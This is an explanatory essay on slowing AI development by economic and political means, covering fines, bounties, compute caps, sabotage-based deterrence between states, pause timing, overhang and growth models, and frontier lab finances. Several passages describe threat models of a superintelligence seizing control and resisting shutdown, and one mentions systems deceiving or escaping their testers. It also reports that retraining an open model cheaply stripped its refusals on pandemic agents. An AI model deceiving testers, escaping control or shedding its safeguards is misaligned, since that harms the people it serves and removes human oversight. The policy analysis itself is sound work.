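# Slowing AI development by economic and political means: deterrence as an approach to extinction risk

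## What does deterrence mean for AI risk, and how does it differ from alignment?

In the debate over extinction risk from artificial intelligence, deterrence means stopping people, companies and states from building a dangerous AI system by making the attempt unprofitable, illegal or likely to fail. Alignment, the better-known approach to the same risk, means making the system pursue what its makers or humanity intend. Someone can favour both, but they require different skills and fail in different ways, and at least one writer argues that alignment work brings the danger closer.

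Extinction risk is the probability that advanced AI leads to the death of all humans. The danger comes from superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks. The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne write in *AI Safety* that an AI with superhuman capacities could use them to pursue any kind of goal, and that some goals might require the destruction of humanity.

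Most discussion of that risk concerns loss of control. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) describes a superintelligent agent with its own aims and some freedom to act, which gains more and more control and eventually uses the Earth for its own ends, whatever the damage to people. Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute who has written a book on neural networks, argues that people could not simply turn such a system off, just as nobody could easily turn off Facebook, because powerful interests grow up around anything a society depends on. He finds the risk convincing but concedes that the argument is still at the stage of toy models and that well-informed people disagree about it sharply.

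### What each approach acts on

Alignment work changes the AI system itself. A standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the answers they prefer. Deterrence instead changes the choices of those who might build such a system. The title of *The Goal*, a page on the advocacy site Extinction Bounties, gives the aim as "Make dangerous researchers switch jobs". Much of the appeal of this approach is that it doesn't require anyone to understand neural networks.

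*Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on extinction risk from AI, breaks a deterrent into its parts, using Taiwan as an example. The United States is the deterrer and China the deterred party. The unwanted action is an invasion, the red line is the start of an attack, and the threatened consequences are possible military intervention and severe economic harm. MIRI's first condition for success is that nobody can take the unwanted action without crossing the red line. This condition is already demanding for AI, because a government would have to find some visible step, perhaps a training run above a certain size, that every path to superintelligence must include.

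A bare model of the builder's choice shows where a deterrent can act. Suppose a project costs *C*, succeeds with probability *s*, and brings its owner *G* if it succeeds. Suppose also that the authorities catch and fine the owner with probability *q*, and that the fine is *F*. An owner who cares only about money goes ahead when

*s* × *G* − *C* − *q* × *F* > 0

With *G* = 100, *C* = 20, *s* = 0.5 and no fine, the project is worth 30 to the owner. A fine of 80 with a 50% chance of conviction reduces that to −10. Cutting the chance of success to 10% without a fine has the same effect.

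The formula leaves out harm to other people. Economists call such harm an externality, meaning that it falls on people who are not party to the activity and that whoever causes it does not compensate them. Extinction would be an unusual externality because it would also kill the owner, but an owner who considers only their own death ignores the deaths of about eight billion other people.

Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, argues that the market rewards safety in aviation because the harm of a crash is immediate and obvious to the people who buy tickets. Airline deaths per passenger have fallen roughly fiftyfold in fifty years. Markets do much worse with asbestos and cigarettes, where the harm takes decades to show, and with air pollution, where it falls on third parties. He expects many of the harms of superintelligence to be of the kind that markets handle badly. A tax or a fine is an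 attempt to make the producer pay for such harms.

### Developers and states, punishment and denial

Deterring developers means using taxes, fines, liability or prohibition to reduce what people and firms expect to gain from building dangerous AI. Deterrence between states means that one state threatens to disable or punish another's attempt to build superintelligence. States rely on threats, which the other side may doubt or resist, because a government can fine a company under its own laws but has no such legal authority over another government.

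Strategists also distinguish deterrence by punishment from deterrence by denial. Punishment leaves the attempt possible but attaches a penalty to it, represented by *q* × *F* in the formula. Denial changes *s* by making the attempt likely to fail. Either can apply to a company or a state.

A fine-insured bounty deters developers by punishment. The offender pays a fine to whoever proves the offence, and insurance guarantees the payment. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposes a global cap on training compute, the computing power used to make a model. The cap is deterrence by denial only if somebody controls the chips, and it is deterrence by punishment if a company can break the cap and pay a penalty afterwards.

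The economic part of the American threat over Taiwan is deterrence by punishment, and a government could threaten the same sanctions against a rival state that trained a forbidden system. The main proposal for deterrence by denial is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which states expect rivals to sabotage any bid for dominance through AI. Sabotage fits this category slightly awkwardly because it is an attack, but it works by making the rival's project fail. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), an essay published by AI Frontiers, defends MAIM against critics and argues that threatening sabotage can be proportionate when the rival is bidding for complete power.

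Courts normally impose penalties after harm has occurred, but no court or defendant would remain after an extinction. Any penalty therefore has to apply to the attempt, or to an earlier step towards it. Denial avoids this problem, but it requires physical control over the project, which a legislature may not have.

### Pauses and capability restraint

A voluntary pause differs from both deterrence and alignment. The company stops training because its own managers judge the next model too dangerous, not because anyone has changed its incentives. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes on this in his own name, describes two such cases in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). A developer can "burn a lead", which means using its head start for safety work until its rivals catch up, or it can drop out of the race and accept that it will fall behind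 while the others continue.

That weakness is the usual argument for going beyond voluntary measures. Miotti and Wasil call voluntary commitments from AI companies an inappropriate and insufficient response to extinction risk. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a summary of the paper that introduced MAIM, argues that governments see these systems as a route to military dominance, and that a pause within industry does not change that.

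Carlsmith's term "capability restraint" is much broader than deterrence. *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (Carlsmith, 2025) defines it as our ability to steer and restrain AI development when safety requires it. His examples include caution by a single developer, limits on compute, money or talent, verifiable voluntary agreements, government enforcement, and social pressure such as boycotts and withdrawals of investment. Enforcement is deterrence in the ordinary sense, and limits on compute are denial. A boycott is a punishment imposed by customers instead of courts. A developer's own caution is restraint without deterrence. Agreements are harder to classify because, as Carlsmith admits, the meaning of "voluntary" becomes unclear once the parties offer each other rewards or threaten penalties.

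### How deterrence and alignment might fit together

If nobody can align a superintelligence, avoiding extinction depends entirely on deterring people from building one. Extinction Bounties starts from that assumption, calling alignment at this level "almost certainly fundamentally impossible". It argues that a system that keeps improving itself will drift from its original goals, that nobody knows how to load human values into a machine, and that every alignment scheme so far has met an impossibility result or a counterexample. It makes this argument in two bullet points, which is little support for such a strong claim. The lack of a convincing blueprint is also what we would expect if the problem were soluble but hard and not yet solved.

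The assumption also sets the highest possible bar for deterrence, because if alignment will never work, human survival depends on deterrence never lapsing. Carlsmith calls the best available result in such a world "costly non-failure", in which people avoid losing control but go without some of the main benefits of superintelligence. Carlsmith doubts that states could maintain a complete halt for decades, because many actors might build AI unsafely, governments change, and research into algorithms is hard to monitor.

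Carlsmith thinks restraint buys time for alignment. In his toy model, the task is to keep the most powerful system each developer has built so far from overtaking the most powerful system it could build safely. Alignment research raises the safe limit, and restraint holds development below that limit in the meantime. In this model it makes little sense to choose between the two, and Carlsmith disagrees with advocates who want safety researchers to abandon technical work and campaign almost exclusively for restraint.

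A deterrent meant to give researchers time to solve alignment has to let them keep working. They need to experiment on capable models, often the same ones that raise concerns about risk. A fine broad enough to scare all machine-learning researchers out of the field would drive out alignment researchers too, and the extra time would be wasted. This kind of deterrent therefore needs a definition of permitted research and a procedure for letting development resume, though someone who thinks alignment is impossible would need neither.

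Nielsen's position is the most uncomfortable of the three for people who work on AI safety, because he thinks society would need safeguards outside the AI system even if alignment succeeded. He argues that a deep understanding of nature can be used for both good and harm. Quantum mechanics, for example, led to semiconductors and much of modern biology, but also to nuclear weapons. A superintelligence would speed up discovery of every sort. If there is some cheap and simple technology that could end humanity, which Nielsen calls a "recipe for ruin", faster discovery makes it more likely that somebody finds it. A system that obeys its owner doesn't remove this risk, because the owner may want the recipe.

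Nielsen argues that we can't rely on aligned systems to refuse dangerous requests, because refusals are easy to remove. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, who spent only a few hundred dollars retraining an open model to make it far more helpful in generating pandemic agents. He also discusses Evo 2, a model of genomes from the Arc Institute. Its developers excluded from the training data all viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes humans, and the model performs very badly when someone asks it for a human virus. But they released the model and its training code openly, and Nielsen thinks it nearly certain that further training on the missing viruses would quickly restore the ability. Militaries and drug companies would also have reasons to build versions without the guardrails. He compares building safeguards into models to making matches safe.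 Societies deal with fire through building codes, materials and detection, on which the United States spent more than 300 billion dollars in 2014, and he calls the equivalent work for AI "external alignment".

Nielsen argues that alignment work can also speed up AI development. Alignment techniques make AI systems do what customers want, so companies have a strong commercial reason to pay for them, and the better products attract more money. His main example is RLHF, which made ChatGPT polite enough for a mass audience. ChatGPT's success then helped set off the present race. He believes that many people who work on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made extinction or something similar more likely, though he hopes he is wrong.

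The commercial link is hard to deny, but whether it raised the risk of extinction depends on how fast the race would have gone if chatbots had kept giving rude answers for another year or two, which nobody has measured. One product launch is also thin evidence for a general law. The safety researcher Steve Byrnes objects that if a single superintelligence ends up dominant, its alignment is what matters. Nielsen replies that alignment is a necessary but subsidiary goal, that the market will supply plenty of it, and that an extra person does more good working on governance or on a pause or slowdown.

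His programme partly overlaps with deterrence. He mentions taxes on AI danger as one idea under exploration, alongside better surveillance and stronger defences against new pathogens. He also leans, with low confidence, towards open release of frontier models (the most capable at a given time), because outsiders can then test them properly. Open release is hard to reconcile with Esvelt's result, and it would undo most forms of denial, since nobody can recall a model from the people who have already copied it.

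### Is it easier to discourage people than to make AI safe?

Andrew Quinn, a proponent of fine-insured bounties, has claimed that discouraging people from working on AI may be easier than making AI safe. If alignment is impossible, the claim is trivially true. If alignment is possible but very hard, the claim depends on facts about people and computer chips.

For deterrence to work, the people driving AI development would first have to respond to penalties. Many surely would. But Extinction Bounties lists among its assumptions that many individuals sincerely believe in a moral duty to end humanity and create AI in its place. A fine would do little to deter them. Denying them the means to build AI might stop them, but that is much harder than persuading an ordinary engineer to leave AI for a job in banking.

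The deterrent would also have to reach the most reckless AI developer, not just the typical one. *Competitively irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025) models a dangerous race as an externality problem, opening with the example of the wartime American and German nuclear programmes. In the model, all competitors end up equally active, and the most reckless one alone determines which levels of activity can be an equilibrium. A policy that makes only the others more cautious therefore doesn't change the possible outcomes. The danger arises as soon as there are two competitors, and each additional one makes the race less reckless. If that carries over to AI, a deterrent that cut the field from five companies to two could make matters worse, while one that cut it to a single company would remove the race. This result comes from one theoretical model, not from observing the AI industry, but it is a reason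 not to measure success by the number of researchers who quit.

Restricted work can also move to places the restriction does not reach, a problem known as leakage. Extinction Bounties' *Making It Global* concedes that if only one or two countries adopt its fines, risky projects can move elsewhere, and that some governments might welcome them. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, an essay sympathetic to slowing down, reports the blogger Scott Alexander's sharper objection that pressure from the safety community would fall mostly on American developers, leaving people elsewhere to decide how competently the dangerous work gets done and whose values shape the future.

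The strongest support for Quinn's claim is that frontier development depends on chips. It needs large amounts of compute from a specialized supply chain, which, as Carlsmith points out, gives anyone who wants to restrain it real leverage. For now, there are few actors to discourage, and they are hard to hide. The same essay explains why this may not last. Algorithms keep improving, research on them is much harder to monitor than a data centre, and each improvement increases what can be done with any compute that isn't controlled. Quinn's claim is therefore much easier to believe over a few years, with a handful of companies to watch, than over the indefinite future, which is how long deterrence would have to work if alignment were impossible.

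## When does slower AI development lower the risk of extinction?

A tax, fine or ban that slows AI development by a few years lowers the risk of extinction only if people are better prepared when somebody builds a superintelligence, or if nobody ever builds one. Otherwise, the delay only postpones any catastrophe. Few deterrents could last forever, so most of the case for slowing down depends on preparation.

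### The argument from time

Carlsmith argues for restraint because it gives people time to make progress on safety and to judge how dangerous the next step is. He criticizes people who accept that humanity might need a slowdown to survive but oppose one anyway. He writes that their position amounts to "our plan is to die" in the scenarios where a slowdown is necessary.

Suppose, for illustration, that the safety work will take ten years on average, and that its chance of succeeding in the next year is the same however long people have worked on it. The time needed then has an exponential distribution, so the chance that the work is still unfinished after *t* years is *e* to the power −*t*/10.

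| Years until superintelligence | Pace of safety work | Chance of being unready |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | normal | 74% |
| 6 | normal | 55% |
| 6 | half | 74% |
| 6 | a quarter | 86% |

Doubling the time available for safety work from three years to six cuts the chance of being unready from 74% to 55%. But if the same slowdown halves the pace of safety work, six years produce only three years' worth of it, and the chance is still 74%. The chance depends on the years multiplied by the pace, so a slowdown lowers it only if safety work slows less than capability work.

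The shorter the delay, the less safety work can slow down before the delay stops helping. Extending the timeline from three years to four helps only if safety work keeps more than three-quarters of its pace. A weak tax could therefore do harm if companies responded by cutting their safety teams first. They might do so, since those teams depend on the same revenue and chips as the rest of the company.

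The example's constant chance of success favors delay, because it means that the problem is soluble and that researchers never run out of promising ideas.

### What people would do with the extra years

Katja Grace, who wrote the AI Impacts essay on slowing down, thinks that even a couple of years could be worth a huge effort, partly for reasons unrelated to research. Relations between governments change often, so each year brings another chance to make an agreement that isn't possible today. Public opinion can move quickly when evidence accumulates, as it did in February 2020, so one year of delay might lead to several more. She also notes that a year of delay gives the world eight billion extra person-years, of which only a tiny part has to be useful. This argument is weak because hardly any of those people work on the problem. Her point about opinion is stronger because opinion can shift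 even if technical research makes no progress.

Carlsmith argues that human alignment researchers are scarce and slow, so if alignment is hard and only humans work on it, the delay would have to be very long. He is more hopeful about automated alignment research, where AI systems do most of the work. This research needs capable models and a lot of compute, so a restriction on AI development would have to allow both.

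Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban, would use the time to make people more intelligent and have them solve alignment. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade. Somebody would have to develop the technique and then produce the enhanced people, who would have to do the research at the speed of a biological brain. Whole brain emulation, running a faithful copy of a human brain on a computer, would avoid that speed limit. Carlsmith thinks it is still a long way off, and cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work on it directly.

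These plans call for quite different deterrents. A three-year delay might be enough for automated research but would be nearly useless for human enhancement. A total ban on frontier models suits human enhancement but rules out most automated research. Whether a slowdown works depends on which plan it serves, so a proposal that doesn't name the plan is incomplete.

### Delay now or delay later

Grace reports an argument for going fast now and stopping later. If the total possible delay is limited, and safety research works better on more advanced systems, it makes sense to save the delay until those systems exist.

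The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) models how the pace of safety research changes once artificial general intelligence (AGI) is ready to deploy. Before anyone can build AGI, researchers must practise on weaker systems and guess which techniques will carry over. Once developers have a system ready to deploy, researchers can study it directly and perhaps use it to help with the work. Bostrom assumes a "safety windfall" at this point, with very rapid progress for weeks or months and fast progress for about another year. Then the easy problems run out, and progress returns to its old rate for a few years before becoming very slow. In many versions of the model, the best plan is to reach AGI faster than we otherwise would and then pause briefly before deployment.

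The worked example shows how much this can matter. With three years left and a three-year delay available, using the delay now leaves a 55% chance of being unready. If safety work goes three times as fast once a nearly finished system exists, three ordinary years followed by a three-year pause are equivalent to twelve ordinary years of work, and the chance falls to 30%.

But the later pause may never happen, which would leave the chance of being unready at the original 74%. With these numbers, a late pause is a better bet than a guaranteed delay today only if it has at least a 44% chance of happening. That is a high bar, because the system will look most valuable to its owner just when it is ready to deploy, and a rival may be only months behind. But the danger will also be more obvious by then, which would make a pause easier to justify.

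Bostrom assumes this windfall, and the whole case for waiting depends on it. The assumption is plausible for ordinary faults, which engineers find by testing the real product. It is less plausible for a system that can deceive its testers or escape from them, because the most informative experiments on such a system are also the most dangerous. Anyone worried about this would want the delay to begin earlier, while the available systems are too weak to do much damage.

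Bostrom also warns that if a pause comes too soon, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse the next one. Carlsmith proposes to "build the brakes" now, so that governments and companies can stop when the evidence justifies it. This seems better than either pausing too soon or putting off the preparation, since setting up chip monitoring or writing a licensing law takes years, which is too long to start after an alarming test result.

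### Whom the delay slows

The example treats AI development as a single project on one schedule, but a deterrent may slow careful developers without slowing reckless ones. Slowing the leader also lets others catch up, which leaves more companies at the frontier and shortens the lead that any of them could use to work on safety.

Even so, a careful developer can be right to slow down alone. Grace built a spreadsheet model in which one developer is careful and the other puts everything into capability. Misaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, plus another 7% chance of locking the world into something mediocre. In the model, the careful developer should put all its effort into safety, even though this reduces its chance of finishing first from 50% to zero. Half of its safety work carries over to the rival, and losing to a half-safe rival is better than winning with unsafe AI.

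Grace says that her models are probably not very good. This one depends heavily on how much safety research carries over to the rival, and the result would reverse if the rival ignored published safety research. But it does show that slowing down can help even when the other side keeps racing, if the side that slows down spends the time on safety research and publishes the results.

A restriction on chips will also miss some developers, and better algorithms make those developers more dangerous every year. Carlsmith starts from an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute needs 3.3 halvings, or a little over two years, to catch up with a leader that has stopped. A developer with a hundredth of the compute needs about four and a half years. Carlsmith expects algorithms to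 improve more slowly during a pause because fewer people would work on them and less compute would be available for experiments, though automated research could speed up progress. He concludes that limits on compute could probably remain effective for at least a few years, and that these would be the most valuable years for safety research.

The effect of a slowdown on risk also depends on where the restricted work goes. Bostrom gives the example of a pause that exempts national security. It would move AI work from companies to the military, where there is less outside scrutiny, more interest in destructive uses, and perhaps less competent alignment work. Public measures of progress might all show a slowdown while the risk increased.

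### The overhang objection

The most common technical objection to a pause is that chips and algorithms keep improving during it, and developers can use everything that has built up once the restriction ends. This stock of unused chips, algorithms or data is called an overhang. If the compute needed for a given result kept halving every eight months through a three-year ban on large training runs, that result would take about 1/23 as much compute by the end of the ban.

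Bostrom fears that a sudden jump in AI capabilities after a pause would be riskier than steady progress. The world would also have missed the chance to learn from weaker systems and adapt to them. In an extreme case, the pause lasts until people can run a superintelligence on consumer hardware, and then no government can control it. Grace adds that smooth progress makes it harder for one party to get far ahead of everyone else, and that people make better decisions when they know how capable current systems are.

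How much an overhang matters depends on how completely developers catch up. Suppose superintelligence is five years away and governments ban large training runs from the end of year one to the end of year four. If developers make up all the lost ground within a few months, superintelligence still arrives in about year five, without any delay, and the ban has prevented the intermediate systems that people would have learned from. If developers recover only half of the three lost years, superintelligence arrives in six and a half years.

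AI development seems unlikely to make up all the lost progress after a restriction ends if the restriction covers chip production as well as chip use, since there would be fewer idle chips. Some progress also comes from building a system, finding its flaws and building the next one, and stored hardware doesn't replace that process. But a ban that covers only the largest training runs, and leaves chip production and algorithm research unrestricted, would very likely create an overhang.

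The other reply concerns how a restriction ends. Carlsmith accepts that overhangs could harm a civilization that hasn't adapted to the stored-up progress, but he thinks we shouldn't picture a single pause after which the race resumes as before. He would prefer something closer to a responsible scaling policy, under which a developer must meet a safety standard before each new level of capability and keep meeting it afterward. Limits on compute would tighten as algorithms improve. The overhang would still exist, but nobody would be allowed to use all of it at once. If the regime suddenly collapsed for political reasons, the risk of a rapid jump in capability would return.

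Some also argue that an overhang already exists and that rapid progress today uses it up. If the money available for hardware grows by a fixed amount each year, spending faster now means slower growth later, and the world gets more years with informative but harmless systems. Grace finds this argument plausible, but also plausibly wrong, and knows of no decisive analysis. Nielsen's account of ChatGPT points against it, because he describes one successful product attracting more money to the field, which would mean the available resources weren't fixed.

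### The case that faster growth is safer

The economists Aschenbrenner and Trammell argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) that faster technological development typically lowers the chance that an existential catastrophe ever happens, even if it raises the danger in the short run. They define an existential catastrophe as one that kills everyone or permanently reduces global welfare to about zero.

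Their result depends on the distinction between state risks and transition risks, explained in Goff (2025). A state risk applies every year the world stays at a given level of technology. Nuclear war is a state risk because it remains possible as long as the weapons exist and nobody has found a way to make them harmless. A transition risk comes from inventing something new and disappears once the technology is established.

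State risk builds up for as long as the world remains in a dangerous period, so faster growth can lower the total by shortening that period. In an illustrative case, the world faces a 1% risk of catastrophe each year until it develops the technology that makes it safe. If this takes fifty years, the chance of survival is about 61%. If growth is twice as fast, it takes twenty-five years and the chance is about 78%. If development stops halfway out of caution, the 1% annual risk continues indefinitely and catastrophe eventually becomes almost certain. Faster growth can still raise the near-term danger if it brings the worst years sooner.

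Wealth strengthens the effect. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and the future they could lose more, so they become willing to give up more consumption for safety. If policy reflects this, risk first rises with technology and then falls, and growth brings the safer period forward. Aschenbrenner and Trammell call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the curve economists use for things that get worse and then better as a country grows rich.

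If each dangerous experiment has a fixed chance of ending the world, transition risk is the same whether people run the experiments early or late, and only giving them up altogether reduces it. But running more experiments each year may make each one more dangerous, perhaps because there is less time to learn from the last. In that case, according to a passage from the paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), faster growth increases transition risk. The safest growth rate is then no longer unlimited, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

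*Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) argues that stagnation is unsafe if a risky technology already exists. The growth rate that minimizes risk is "typically positive and may easily be high", according to the December 2025 abstract posted on the economics blog Marginal Revolution.

This result is less relevant to slowing AI than it first seems. One version of the abstract, by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, limits the claim to "sector-neutral" acceleration, in which all technologies speed up together. A tax on frontier AI would instead slow one technology, whose main danger looks like a transition risk, and could leave vaccines and clean energy to develop as fast as before. The model would be a reason to oppose such a tax mainly if the world will rely on AI for protection from other dangers.

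The model's result also depends on a government, or something like one, responding sensibly to danger. In criticism quoted in a comment on the forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman objected that the first version treats policy on existential risk as a collective decision by the whole world to maximize utility. A company that gets the profit and imposes most of the risk on others does not make decisions this way. Aschenbrenner and Trammell partly allow for this, and say that the benefit of acceleration would be canceled if policy failures were extreme enough or if acceleration directly raised the risk enough. People who worry about extinction from AI generally believe that both conditions hold.

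The philosopher David Thorstad questions two other assumptions of the model, according to a forum *Summary* of his paper *High risk, low reward*. The model ties risk to consumption, when the most worrying risks probably come from technology itself, and it assumes that enough labour spent on safety will reduce the risk. Aschenbrenner had already warned about the second assumption in the first version, which he published alone. If risk grows strongly with the size of the economy and returns to research diminish quickly, a catastrophe may be impossible to avert in the end.

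The growth models and the argument from time make different assumptions about what produces safety. In the worked example, safety comes from years of work. In the growth models, it comes from greater wealth and more advanced technology, so a society that stands still for ten years ends up hardly any safer. Which assumption fits AI depends on whether safety research needs frontier models. If the research can't be done without them, extra time before they exist adds little safety. The argument from time still holds if useful work can go ahead without them.

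Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use the same kind of economics to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They also imagine a benevolent planner, but ask whether the planner should develop transformative AI, which performs every economically valuable task better than people do. An aligned AI would run a fully automated economy for human benefit, while a misaligned AI would take over and people would die out, at once or later. The planner would pay a great deal to reduce that risk and, if it can't be eliminated, would often choose not to build the AI.

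The result depends on how much good extreme wealth can do. Suppose that welfare has a ceiling of 100, ordinary life is worth 90, and extinction is worth 0. Even a perfect outcome adds only 10, so the planner should refuse any gamble with more than a 10% chance of extinction. If welfare has no ceiling, a sufficiently rich future can justify almost any gamble. Growiec and Prettner find that their baseline conclusion fails only when welfare has no ceiling, and that even then the planner would pay heavily for safety.

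Some of their assumptions are pessimistic. They assume that a takeover by AI is the expected result of building it, that the takeover would be irreversible, and that one system would end up in charge. But they leave out accidents and deliberate misuse, so they think their total understates the risk. For judging a deterrent, their model has the advantage of being about AI itself, while Aschenbrenner and Trammell's has the advantage of accounting for the dangers of a world without superintelligence.

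### What delay costs

About 170,000 people die every day, and a safe superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths. Bostrom therefore compares AI development to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. When *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives people a longer expected life if

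(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below 97%. The startling figure comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence gave people only 20 more years, the same formula would put the limit at 33%.

Bostrom asks how long to delay launching AI while safety improves. He finds that the best delay is usually zero when the initial risk is low, and a single-digit number of years when it is higher. Safety progress favours an early launch if it is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small, or very slow, because waiting gains little. The longest delays are best when the rate of progress is between these extremes. If the risk is extremely high and hardly falls, it is best never to launch.

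Carlsmith accepts the structure of this argument but thinks Bostrom overstates the harm of waiting. Bostrom assumes people have 40 years left to live and converts this into a 2.5% annual chance of death. Carlsmith divides 60 million deaths a year by eight billion people and gets 0.75%. For a delay of only a few years, Carlsmith's figure seems more appropriate because it is close to the share of people who will die each year. He also estimates the risk of waiting for civilization as a whole, assuming a 0.1% annual risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI.

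The choice between these figures matters a great deal. Suppose the risk from launching superintelligence falls by about a tenth of its remaining value each year, and a safe superintelligence would remove the background risk completely. Waiting then lowers the total risk of extinction as long as the yearly fall in AI risk is larger than the background risk for that year.

| Background risk per year | Launch when AI risk has fallen to | Wait if AI risk starts at 50% | Wait if AI risk starts at 20% |
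|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5%, death of an individual (Bostrom) | 20% | 9 years | none |
| 0.75%, death of an individual (Carlsmith) | 7% | 20 years | 11 years |
| 0.1%, end of civilization (Carlsmith) | 1% | 39 years | 30 years |

The longer waits in the table shouldn't be taken literally, because safety research would be unlikely to keep up the same pace for decades. But the table shows why careful people can recommend very different delays for the same problem. If only the lives of people now alive count, the deaths during each year of delay weigh heavily against waiting. If the aim is to avoid extinction, the calculation leaves out most of those deaths, terrible as they are, and the case against waiting is much weaker. Carlsmith gives great weight to future generations and supports at least a few years of delay, potentially quite a bit more.

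Bostrom deliberately left future generations out of his 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. In its introduction, he sets aside the question of which timing would minimize existential risk. He says in the comments on *Optimal timing for superintelligence* that he wouldn't argue that counting only existing people is correct, and that it may be one part of a more plausible view. In 2003, he had shown that very long delays could in theory be best for humanity's long-term future if they lowered existential risk. The 2026 paper has still angered people who fear extinction. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads it as an argument for acceleration, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

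Even among existing people, some lose more by waiting than others. The old and the sick may not live to see a later launch, and people with miserable lives have less to lose from an early one. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off therefore shortens the best delay. Risk aversion lengthens it, because few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* suggests that humanity as a whole could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more. Safety techniques that make the gamble look better to them could then bring the launch forward, and the overall risk might not fall.

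Other dangers continue during a delay and may grow. Bostrom and Carlsmith both worry that AI systems short of superintelligence will make biological weapons easier to produce. If so, a pause could hold the world at an especially dangerous stage, a new form of the state risk in the growth models. Carlsmith sees this as a reason to pause earlier, if at all. He also notes that the years just after a safe superintelligence is launched might be dangerous too, in which case launching sooner would remove less of the background risk than the models assume.

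Some of the benefits of AI could arrive before AGI does. Grace thinks that narrow AI could help a good deal with medicine and ageing, especially if effort moved there from more dangerous systems. Bostrom doubts that this would happen quickly, since new treatments need long trials and then take years to reach most of the world, but he agrees that the effect would be large if it came. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait fifty years before launching AGI, because fewer people would die during that wait than now die in ten years.

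In 2024 the economist Charles Jones modeled how much risk a society should accept in exchange for growth. As Bostrom describes the model, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant annual risk of extinction. The answer is very sensitive to how quickly extra consumption loses its value. According to Thompson's summary in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), explosive growth is worth the existential risk only if utility is close to logarithmic, so that each doubling of consumption adds about the same satisfaction, or if people expect large gains in life expectancy. The longer lives Bostrom describes therefore matter much more to Jones's result than greater wealth does. In 2025 Jones estimated that it would be worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year to avert catastrophic risk from AI.

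In these models, a rule that responds to evidence does better than any fixed delay, but only if the people in charge are willing to act on a failed safety test. None of the calculations gives a date on which a pause should end. In one of his last models, Bostrom assumes that nobody knows how dangerous the first AGI is, and gives equal weight to seven possible levels of risk between 1% and 99%. Researchers run a new test each time they have cut the risk by another fifth, and more dangerous systems fail more often. The best policy is to launch quickly after repeated passes and keep waiting after failures. Carlsmith likewise objects to campaigners who would keep a restriction until there is a formal proof of safety, because by then another year of delay might do more harm than good.

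## Is profit what drives the building of superintelligence?

The argument for making frontier AI less profitable has four premises:

1. The expectation of profit drives much of the work at the frontier.
2. If developers and investors expect less profit, they will invest less.
3. If they invest less, AI will progress more slowly.
4. If AI progresses more slowly, the risk of extinction will be lower.

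The first three premises concern whether a weaker profit motive would slow AI at all, and the last depends on what people do with the extra time.

If profit is the main force behind the race to build superintelligence, removing it might achieve much of what a moratorium would while restricting personal freedom less. Governments can already reduce profits by taxing companies and restricting what they sell. This approach appeals to people who fear extinction but object to the surveillance that a worldwide ban might need. Some pressure to take risks would remain, for instance from researchers who want to publish a breakthrough, but it would probably be weaker.

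### Who pays for the frontier

OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027. In *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, Dina (2026) compiles these figures from press reports. In the third quarter the company had revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss of about $13.5 billion. It expects revenue to triple next year, from $35 billion to about $105 billion.

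*OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (Channel NewsAsia, 2026) describes an earlier company forecast for the five years to 2030. OpenAI expected total revenue of $840 billion and spending of about $856 billion on compute and infrastructure. That spending alone would exceed revenue, even before salaries.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, is much closer to covering its costs. Its revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026). Its operating loss for that half-year was $693 million. Its net loss was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was a non-cash charge caused by a rise in its own valuation.

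Even so, Anthropic has promised to spend far more than it earns. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that it agreed to pay Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036 and SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion by 2029. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) puts its total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. If quarterly revenue stayed at the third quarter's $16.8 billion, Anthropic would take about twelve years to bring in that much.

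Spending on this scale makes sense to investors only if they expect large profits later. OpenAI is trying to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. An investor who wants a 10% annual return, and who expects profits to stay level, would need the company to earn $125 billion a year to justify that price, more than three times its entire expected revenue for 2026. Because OpenAI is still losing money, its later profits would have to be even higher to make up for the wait. OpenAI tells investors that future returns will offset today's costs, according to reporter.gr's *OpenAI* (2026). If investors stopped believing this, OpenAI couldn't replace their money with revenue from sales. The $122 billion it had raised in March was already on course to run out by 2028.

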